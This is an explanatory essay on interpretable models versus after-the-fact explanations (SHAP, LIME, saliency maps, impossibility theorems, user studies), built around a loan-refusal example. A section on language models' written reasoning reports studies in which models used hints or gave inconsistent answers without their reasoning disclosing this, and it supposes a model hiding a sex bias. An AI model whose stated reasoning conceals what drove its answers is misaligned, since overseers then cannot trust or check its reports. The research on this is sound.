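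In the October 2026 leaderboard, ensembled xRFM has a rating of 1,336, between the EBM and CatBoost. Most of its advantage over the EBM comes from numerical outcomes, where it scores 1,495 to the EBM's 1,150 and nearly matches CatBoost's 1,521. On classification, it leads the EBM by only 20 points.

xRFM's developers describe it as interpretable, but it is harder to read than a GAM. Dana's lender could learn that the external estimate counts heavily in deciding which borrowers resemble her. But to see why her predicted risk is 62 percent, someone would have to follow a sum over perhaps thousands of past borrowers, and no single curve would show how that risk changes as her external estimate rises.

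Locally linear models give each person their own linear formula. A neural network takes Dana's record as input and produces the weights that the model uses to calculate her score. Suppose the average applicant has an external estimate of 72 and 16 satisfactory accounts, while Dana has 68 and 10. If the network gives her a weight of −0.10 for each point of the estimate and −0.05 for each account, being 4 points and 6 accounts below average adds 0.40 and 0.30 to her score. With a starting value of −0.20, the total is 0.50, which corresponds to a risk of 62 percent.

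These contributions add up exactly to the model's output, unlike the slope that LIME fits. But the formula is reliable only for Dana's current record. If her estimate rose to 71, the network might produce different weights for her new record, so she could not use the −0.10 to work out her new risk.

The linear form guarantees very little by itself. A network could put the entire score on one input and vary that input's weight from person to person to produce any score. Developers can prevent this by requiring the weights to be similar for similar people. The stricter the requirement, the closer the model comes to an ordinary linear one, and the more accuracy it is likely to lose.

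All three methods keep part of the model readable, but people can follow only the distilled GAM from input to output. For the other two, a developer still has to decide whether the readable part answers the question a doctor or an applicant will ask.

### Text and images

Interpretable models lose more accuracy when the input is text. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, studied models that infer a customer's rating from the wording of a review. They scored each model for interpretability and compared the score with the model's accuracy. Accuracy generally rose as interpretability fell, but in some cases a more interpretable model was the better choice.

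The simplest models struggle with this task partly because they ignore word order. "I expected it to be bad, but it was good" and "I expected it to be good, but it was bad" contain the same words, so a model that adds up points for each word must give them the same rating. Adding terms for pairs of neighbouring words would let the model distinguish the two sentences, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible ordered pairs.

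Text can also make a model hard to interpret when it is just one column in a table. *Beyond IID* uses a large language model to turn each piece of text into 32 numbers. An EBM could draw a curve for each number and would still be formally additive, but readers couldn't tell whether a curve was wrong, because the numbers have no plain meaning. For longer texts, an older method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight usually predicted better than the language model's numbers.

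Images raise the same problem. Prior Labs describes a benchmark of 20 data sets that pair a table with an image column. For most of the models tested, a separate neural network first converts each image into numbers, which a further step compresses to 30. An interpretable model using those 30 numbers would explain only the last step of the prediction.

For tasks that use only images or text, researchers have so far made only parts of an accurate network readable. In Rudin's bird classifier, people can follow the comparisons between parts of pictures, but not the rest of the network's computation. Language models with most of their weights set to zero are easier to trace but much less capable.

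## Whether after-the-fact explanations describe the model

When no readable model is accurate enough, as often happens with images and text, developers have to rely on after-the-fact explanations. Such an explanation helps people check the model only if it matches what the model computes.

### Rudin's argument from imperfect fidelity

Rudin argues that an explanation can never completely match the model it explains. If it gave the same output as the model on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. In her example, an explanation that agrees with a black box 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. She concludes that people can trust neither that explanation nor the model.

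A lender could find those cases by comparing the two outputs. An explanation that gives the right output for the wrong reason is harder to notice. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race, so an explanation that uses race can reproduce such a model's predictions fairly well. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

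Her argument applies to an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but many explanations are narrower. If the software has run Dana's record with an external estimate of 72 and the ensemble accepted it, then 72 would have been enough. That fact leaves out nearly everything else about the 500 trees, but an incomplete description can be correct and useful.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) goes further and defends explanations that are partly wrong, because scientists learn from models that contain known falsehoods and even a readable model only approximates the world. But this defence works only if users know where an explanation departs from the model. A physicist who ignores friction knows roughly when it matters, but a loan officer with a list of three reasons from LIME usually does not know where the list is wrong.

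Even a perfect explanation would describe only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a model can predict accurately without working the way the world works. A correct explanation of the pneumonia model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, even though asthma doesn't make pneumonia less dangerous. They conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that testing them takes outside evidence, such as an experiment.

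Rudin's argument therefore shows that simplified explanations are imperfect, but not how imperfect they are. Researchers have tried to measure that in several ways.

### When methods disagree

One way to check an explanation is to apply several methods to the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They mainly compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input raised or lowered the prediction.

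Krishna and colleagues defined scores for how closely two explanation methods agree. Suppose two methods each list five inputs as reasons for Dana's refusal, and four inputs appear on both lists. The feature agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. If only two of those four have the same position on both lists, the rank agreement is 2/5, or 0.4.

The researchers compared six explanation methods on four data sets. When a neural network classified news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored regions, had a feature agreement of 0.95. Two methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, or practically none.

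Two methods can also disagree when both are right, because they measure different things. Suppose a risk score adds 2 points for each recent inquiry and 1 point for each late payment. An applicant has an average number of inquiries but five more late payments than average. A method that measures the effect of a small change ranks inquiries first, at 2 points against 1. SHAP compares her with the average applicant and gives 5 points to late payments and none to inquiries. A user who sees only the two rankings may not realize that both are correct.

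People often choose between conflicting explanations for weak reasons. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of such explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants often chose a method because it had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it, or because its result matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had faced such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring fidelity. Relying on intuition is particularly risky, because a doctor might have rejected the one explanation that revealed the asthma rule.

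*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Saliency maps and random weights

For image networks, a common explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This gradually destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change.

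The simplest maps show the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without a trained model.

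Maps from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, also looked misleading. After the researchers randomized several layers, a bird was still recognizable in the map, but the pixels shown as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

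*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the earlier case against guided backpropagation. It tested the method on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. It may therefore have failed the original test partly because of the choice of images, since a picture with one object leaves little else to highlight.

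Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, because a map can change with the weights and still describe them badly. Rudin adds that a map shows which part of a picture a network uses, but not how it uses that part. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost the same.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods. The theorem concerns people who use an attribution to work out how the model would respond if one input changed. It covers every method with two properties:

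- Completeness (SHAP's local accuracy condition): the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some comparison group.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate curves, each input gets the attribution its own curve would get alone.

The theorem also assumes that some members of the comparison group lie outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption.

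A made-up model with one input, the external risk estimate, shows why the result holds. Because there is only one input, completeness means its attribution must equal Dana's risk minus the average risk. The example assumes that the five estimates below are equally common among applicants.

| External risk estimate | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 64% | 10% |
| 63 | 70% | 54% |
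| 68 (Dana) | 62% | 62% |
| 73 | 54% | 70% |
| 78 | 10% | 64% |
| Average | 52% | 52% |
| Attribution for Dana | +10 points | +10 points |

Under model A, raising Dana's estimate to 73 lowers her risk to 54 percent, just below the lender's limit of 55. Under model B, the same change raises her risk to 70 percent. Both models give her the same attribution, so she cannot tell from it whether to raise or lower her estimate. The proof generalizes this example by showing that, whatever a model does near Dana, someone can adjust it far away from her until the average, and with it the attribution, takes any chosen value.

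Formally, let a user apply any rule for telling two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of recognizing each kind correctly. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can improve on that trade-off for every model in the class.

The theorem does not show that SHAP miscalculates, and it implies little about any particular trained model. A user who knew that risk always falls as the estimate rises could rule out model B, and the attributions are reliable for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested whether the problem arises in practice with networks trained on five tabular and three image data sets. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive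 to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they use only the model's behaviour near the case, but on images every method was close to guessing.

To answer a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it many times. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an input ever changes the output by a worrying amount. If the output cannot change too abruptly, any such effect must cover some minimum share of the input's range. If that share is 5 percent, 45 random trials have a 90 percent chance of finding the effect (1 − 0.95^45). The required number of runs grows quickly when inputs act together, and an example with ten pixels took roughly 20,000.

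### Later theory and tests

The more recent *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify other cases more than the prediction alone does. The paper proves that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep, but becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients and counterfactuals become informative when the user knows that the model's output cannot change too sharply.

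For example, suppose Dana learns that an estimate of 72 would bring her risk down to 53 percent. If the model's risk figure can jump by any amount between one estimate and the next, she knows nothing about her risk at 73. If the lender guarantees that one more point never changes the risk by more than 1 percentage point, she knows her risk at 73 is at most 54 percent, which would still be enough. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations need such extra information about the model. This partly supports Rudin, since the guarantees are available only for models that are already fairly simple or smooth.

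*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for correlated inputs can fail to represent even very simple functions, and suggests scoring groups of inputs together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. Suppose a lender's data contain income and debt-to-income ratio, which are closely correlated. Training from one random starting point may produce a model that relies more on income, and training from another may produce an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking of the inputs by importance must then change when the lender retrains, declare the two inputs tied, or be wrong about one of the models.

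Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found that the rankings changed on retraining in 68 percent of them. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. The average gives a more stable picture of the data, but Dana's refusal came from one model, which the average may not describe.

Explanations are usually hard to check because nobody knows the right answer, but a readable model avoids this problem. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to detect past heart attacks in a US health survey. They could read the exact importance of every input from this model. They then applied LIME and a sampling version of SHAP to it as if it were a black box. With 500 samples, SHAP's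 ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.870 with the true one, so it put about 94 percent of pairs of inputs in the right order. LIME levelled off at 0.626, or about 81 percent, and found roughly six of the ten most important inputs.

This test concerns importance across the whole population, so an explanation of one person's result could be better or worse than the test suggests. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared three explanation methods on 32 data sets. It found that the quality of explanations depended mainly on how complex the data were and how the inputs were distributed, and that accurate models did not always have good explanations.

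All these results assume an honest explainer, but explanations can also be made to mislead on purpose.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer propose a direct test of fidelity. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, someone who has only the explanation should be able to reproduce the model's predictions.

For SHAP, they compute the attributions for a few hundred or more training cases. They plot each input's attributions against its values, sort the values into 20 bins and join the bin averages into a curve. To predict for a new person, they read one number off each curve, add the numbers and add a constant. They then compare the result with the black box's output on held-out cases, using

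R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the model's outputs)

A perfect copy scores 1. Always predicting the model's average output scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

This test measures how much of the model a reader could recover from one curve per input, so it can miss effects that depend on combinations, as with the two drugs that cancel each other out. If the four combinations are equally common and the model is perfect, a patient on drug A alone has an output of 1, compared with an average of 0.5. SHAP gives 0.25 to each input, which together make up the difference. For a patient on both drugs, the output is 0 and each input gets −0.25. The average attribution for drug A is therefore zero, whether or not patients take it. Both curves are flat and R² is 0, even though SHAP accounted exactly for every patient's output.

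Selbæk and Hammer applied it to four types of complex model on 13 real data sets and 9 artificial ones. They also tested two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets one input to the same value in everyone's record and averages the predictions. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes in the input, which keeps the altered records closer to real ones. The table shows the average R² on the real data. For the last column, they rescaled each curve to fit the model's outputs as well as possible.

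| Source of the curves | Curves as they are | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Shuffling the values along each SHAP curve lowered R² from 0.798 to −0.416, so the score depends on the content of the explanation. LIME's large improvement after rescaling suggests that its curves have roughly the right shape but are too flat.

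As a further control, the researchers built curves from the model's average prediction at each value of an input, without using any explanation method. After rescaling, these curves scored 0.781, which is better than LIME and only 0.042 below SHAP. Simple averages of a model's predictions therefore convey much of what the explanations do.

The ranking of methods depended on whether the inputs were related. Selbæk and Hammer proved that if the inputs are independent, adding up PDP curves gives the best possible summary of a model among summaries that use one curve per input. SHAP scored slightly lower than PDP on all five artificial data sets with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average. On the real data, where inputs are related, SHAP scored 0.096 higher and did better on 12 of the 13 sets, probably because PDP runs the model on combinations of inputs that rarely occur, such as an excellent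 risk estimate for someone with a long record of missed payments.

They also tested the measures other researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged explanations on purpose and checked how often each measure rated the intact version better, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance.

| Measure | What it rewards | Noise added | Values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Attributions that match the effect of replacing several inputs | 98.7% | 99.8% |
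| Rebuilding test | Recovering the model's output | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that change little when the inputs do | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Attributions that match the effect of small random changes | 88.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Attributions concentrated on few inputs | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | Attributions concentrated on few inputs | 33.3% | 28.3% |

The damaged explanation usually got better sparseness and complexity scores than the real one, because random noise tends to inflate a few inputs and makes the list look more focused. Infidelity worked on noise but usually gave the shuffled version a better score than the real one. A developer who picks an explanation method by any of these three scores could end up with a worse one. The rebuilding test did no better than faithfulness correlation, as Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge.

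They think their results are some evidence against Rudin's view. Their black-box models predicted outcomes slightly better than a GAM did, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP nearly matched the GAM. A developer can therefore keep the extra accuracy and still give users almost as much information about the outcomes as a GAM would.

But that comparison measures how well the rebuilt predictor forecasts outcomes, not how well it matches the black box. The SHAP curves miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap in accuracy to combinations of inputs, which the curves cannot show. The explanation is therefore likely to be weakest where the black box differs most from a GAM. If a GAM would have accepted Dana and the ensemble refuses her because of an unusual combination of facts, the curves will not show that combination.

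### Language models' written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. The answer can depend on the reasoning, so the reasoning is not strictly a post-hoc explanation. But the network computes every word from its weights and the preceding text, and the reasoning may not mention everything that affected the answer.

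In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

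*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a test without hints. The researchers asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked again with the two things swapped. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both versions, which cannot be right, and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13 percent of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did it in 0.04 percent. This test and the hint test measure different failures, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

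Written reasoning is more dependable when a model needs it to solve the problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that were too complicated to use without working through them in writing. The reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different rates. But the pattern suggests that models are most likely to leave out influences that don't require written steps. If a language model reviewed Dana's application and favoured men, it could do so without writing out any steps, and its reasoning might discuss only her credit history. To check for this bias, the lender would have to change her sex in the application, run it again many times and compare the decisions.

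## What explanations do for the people who read them

An explanation can match a model closely and still be useless to the person reading it, because its usefulness depends on what that person wants to do. In the case of Dana's loan, a developer may want to predict what the model will do with the next applicant. A loan officer may want to catch the model's mistakes, or to make better decisions with the model than without it. Dana wants to contest her refusal. An explanation can help with one of these goals and not the others, so experiments have to measure how much it helps with each one separately.

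### Predicting what a model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some people used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used a model with eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula, and the other half saw only the predicted price. The two-input formula adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. For ordinary apartments, both models gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

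In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Those who had a model then guessed what it would predict for new apartments. People who could see the two-input formula came closest. The test statistics imply that a random person from this group would guess more accurately than a random person from the other groups about 73 percent of the time. People who saw the eight-input formula made the worst guesses, worse even than those who saw no formula.

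In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found no overall advantage for readable models. They ran one study with 168 people who worked in education and another with 168 who worked in real estate. Participants had to say whether a model would predict that a student would fail, or that a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one readable model (a linear regression or a small decision tree) and one random forest, with or without SHAP values.

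People predicted the readable models' output no better than the forest's and were no better at naming the most important input. They also found the readable models more confusing. Many people who saw a tree chose an input at its top or at one of its end points as the most important, although the instructions showed that a different one mattered more.

This is fairly weak evidence against readable models. Everyone, including people with the random forest, saw a ranking of the inputs by importance. Each person also answered only one question of each kind per model, which gave about 160 answers for each type of model in each study, so a real difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected. But the tree result suggests that people need some training to read even a simple diagram.

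### Catching a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms to test whether people would correct an obvious flaw in the apartment model, which adds $700,000 to the price for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the model's formula corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. In a comparison of one random person from each group, the person without the formula moved further from the model's price about 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. In a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, the figure was about 60 percent.

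The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw the formula again did worse if they weren't warned, but the formula made no significant difference for those who were.

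Either change is easy to make, but neither made the formula an advantage. The researchers did benefit from reading it, because they could see how much weight the model gave to bathrooms and so knew which apartments would fool it. Caruana's team found the faults in their pneumonia model in a similar way. A readable model may therefore be more useful to a developer who has time to look for faults than to someone who has to get through a list of cases.

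But developers miss faults too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Six used the charts that InterpretML draws for a GAM, and five used SHAP charts for boosted trees. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they set the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as a careless developer might when filling in missing ages, which produced a spike in the age chart.

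Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed a problem with age. One saw the spike, could not explain it and concluded that it "makes sense". Only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six issues, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers scrambled the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. People who saw the scrambled charts had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably. Fewer than 6 percent could accurately say what the scores on the charts meant.

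The GAM charts worked better than the SHAP charts. People read the GAM charts more accurately and with less effort, and those who saw scrambled GAM charts doubted the model more than those who saw scrambled SHAP charts. Nori and Jenkins, two members of the team, had helped create InterpretML and so had a stake in this comparison, but the team had registered its main analyses in advance.

Explanations have also failed to help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right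 73.0 percent of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the areas the model had relied on. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
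| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have undone more than half of the damage or added to it.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers trained to predict age and then presented as a model of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. The map did reveal the fault, though some saliency maps barely depend on the model and might not have. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating before they can use it. Here, they needed to know that a pneumonia model should rely on the lungs to recognize the highlighted bones as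 a warning.

### Making better decisions

A person who never catches a model's mistakes can still make better decisions with the model, because it may be right more often than the person. In the apartment experiments, people with a model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one. Showing people the model's formula did not make them follow the model more closely, although they would have done better on average by copying its price.

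The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's price after seeing it:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-input formula and the hidden eight-input one.

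In the clinicians' study, accuracy with the standard model was 1.5 points higher with heat maps than without, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that this may be chance. By contrast, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses an experiment in which people judged whether a text was deceptive, and finds that all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. It also covers an experiment in which people judged whether a text was positive or negative. If people had used the explanations as well as possible, their accuracy could have been roughly 10 percent higher in one task and 15 percent higher in the other than with the AI's prediction alone.

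The most current overview is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. AI agents searched for peer-reviewed experiments in which people worked with generative AI, and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so a typical person with AI outperformed about 70 percent of those working without it. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

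Compared with working alone, people improved more with an AI's help in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it did not (p = 0.002). This is the broadest evidence in favour of explanations, but it does not show that they caused the larger improvement. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues, who call these results exploratory, also compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons.

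An explanation can also improve decisions just by being persuasive. Suppose a loan officer working alone gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a model gets 80 right. If the explanations persuade her to follow the model every time, she gets 80 right, even though she cannot tell which of its predictions are wrong.

If she overrules the model ten times and is right four times, she corrects four mistakes and adds six, which leaves her with 78. That is better than she would do alone but worse than the model, which is the average pattern in the meta-analysis. To beat the model, she has to be right more than half the times she overrules it. Explanations that merely persuade people will not help her do this, and they do harm when the model is as bad as the one that diagnosed pneumonia from age.

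### Objections to the experiments

Defenders of explanations can reply that most experiments are too short for people to learn how to use the explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never saw the right answers. Without those answers, people have little chance to learn which explanations go with bad predictions.

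Berger and colleagues compared how well people did with AI help against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. People who saw explanations but never learned the right answers did 0.31 standard deviations worse than that benchmark. Those who got both explanations and the right answers did 0.30 better, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. In studies without explanations, learning the right answers seemed to make little difference.

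This is a promising result, but only 24 of the 370 measurements combined explanations with feedback on the right answers. No study varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the better results may have had another cause. The apartment experiments gave people feedback during practice, but only on ordinary apartments, so people could not learn from it how to handle an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

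The feedback that helps in a laboratory is often missing at work. Dana's lender, for example, gets it late or never. The lender could instead train its loan officers on old applications whose outcomes it already knows, including some that the model got wrong.

Critics also point out that many participants are lay people with little at stake. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people doing paid online tasks gained less from AI than other participants, so studies that rely on them may underestimate its benefits. In the survey of data scientists, those who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the biased models misled the clinicians even though they were doing a version of their own job.

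A better reply is that the explanations themselves were poor. The GAM charts were easier to read than the SHAP charts, and a one-line warning removed the harm from the apartment formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest alerting users to unusual cases, asking for their own judgment before they see the prediction, and showing the model's formula only on request. Their experiments partly support the first two suggestions, but the third has not been tested.

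An explanation can also name inputs that its reader doesn't understand. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone because her "character" is too low. She can read that reason without knowing what the lender measured, just as Dana can read her external risk estimate without knowing what went into it. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two data sets, one about telephone customers and the other about smokers. For each data set, the researchers chose the ten inputs that predicted best and kept the five that people understood best. The models stayed accurate, but the researchers have yet to test whether people make better use of the resulting explanations.

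### Contesting a decision

None of the apartment, public-policy, data-science and hospital experiments tested whether explanations help people contest decisions. Bell and colleagues mention appealing a loan refusal as one purpose of explanations, but their participants only predicted outputs and named important inputs.

Success at those tasks may not carry over to an appeal. Dana has to find a wrong fact in her file, or convince a reviewer that the model gave too much weight to a correct one. She has some advantages over the clinicians because she knows her own finances and has a strong reason to study the explanation closely. But she sees only one decision, so she cannot compare her case with others. A plausible list of reasons might also persuade her to accept a refusal she could have overturned.

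Researchers could test this by planting errors in some applicants' files, giving half of the applicants an explanation, and letting all of them appeal. They would need to count both the mistaken refusals that people accepted and the correct refusals that people appealed. If an explanation led everyone to appeal, every mistake would be caught, but the lender's staff would have to review every refusal.

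## Why access to code and weights is not understanding

Loan officers and clinicians usually see a model's output and perhaps an explanation of it, while its developers can also read the training code, print every weight and rerun any prediction to inspect the intermediate numbers. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that this access does not amount to understanding. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students learn in courses what such lines do. Training then sets millions of weights. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the network's exact response to a photograph, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could explain how it tells a cat from a dog, other than by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

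### A written rule and a trained one

Suppose a programmer at Dana's lender writes a lending rule by hand:

refuse if external estimate ≤ 70 and satisfactory accounts ≤ 12

The rule refuses Dana, who has an estimate of 68 and ten accounts. Someone chose each number in the rule, so an auditor can ask that person why the limit is 70 and not 65.

Suppose the lender trains a neural network on the 23 facts in its credit files, with three layers of 1,000 units between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds the results. It passes on the total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has 2,024,000 weights (23,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000), not counting a few thousand constants. The lender could print the weights on about 4,000 pages.

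One entry might show that the weight from unit 212 in the first layer to unit 640 in the second is 0.0137, a number nobody chose. It affects Dana only if unit 212 gives a positive total for her, which depends on her 23 facts and 23 other weights. Whether it raises or lowers her risk depends on how the later layers use the output of unit 640, which can differ between applicants.

The order in which a model's units are listed within a layer is arbitrary. If a developer swaps units 212 and 213 along with all the weights attached to them, every prediction stays the same. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2,500 possible orders, so two printouts of a model's weights could differ on almost every page and still describe the same lending rule.

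Lillicrap and Kording think people can understand a system only if it has a compact description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for the board game Go, despite a long history of books on its strategy. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not easily get below about 100,000 weights, and people could not understand the smaller networks either. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that much of what such a network learns is a large amount of detail about the world. For example, no general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them.

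This argument is much weaker for Dana's loan. An additive model predicts defaults in the FICO records about as well as boosted trees do, so most of what anyone has learned from those records can be described fairly briefly. A network with two million weights would put the same information in a form people can't read, even though a readable form exists. There may be no such short description of what models learn from images and language.

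### More than anyone can survey

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that a model's weights and intermediate results are neither sufficient nor necessary for explaining what it does. They are not sufficient because someone still has to summarize them. Similarly, physicists know the equations for three bodies pulling on one another but have no general formula for where the bodies will end up. A useful explanation may also ignore the weights and intermediate results altogether, much as engineers predict the flow of water without following its molecules. Zednik also notes that deep networks often represent an abstract property in a way that does not correspond to any single weight. If the lender's network had learned something like "recently in financial trouble", someone searching the printout one number at a time would not find it.

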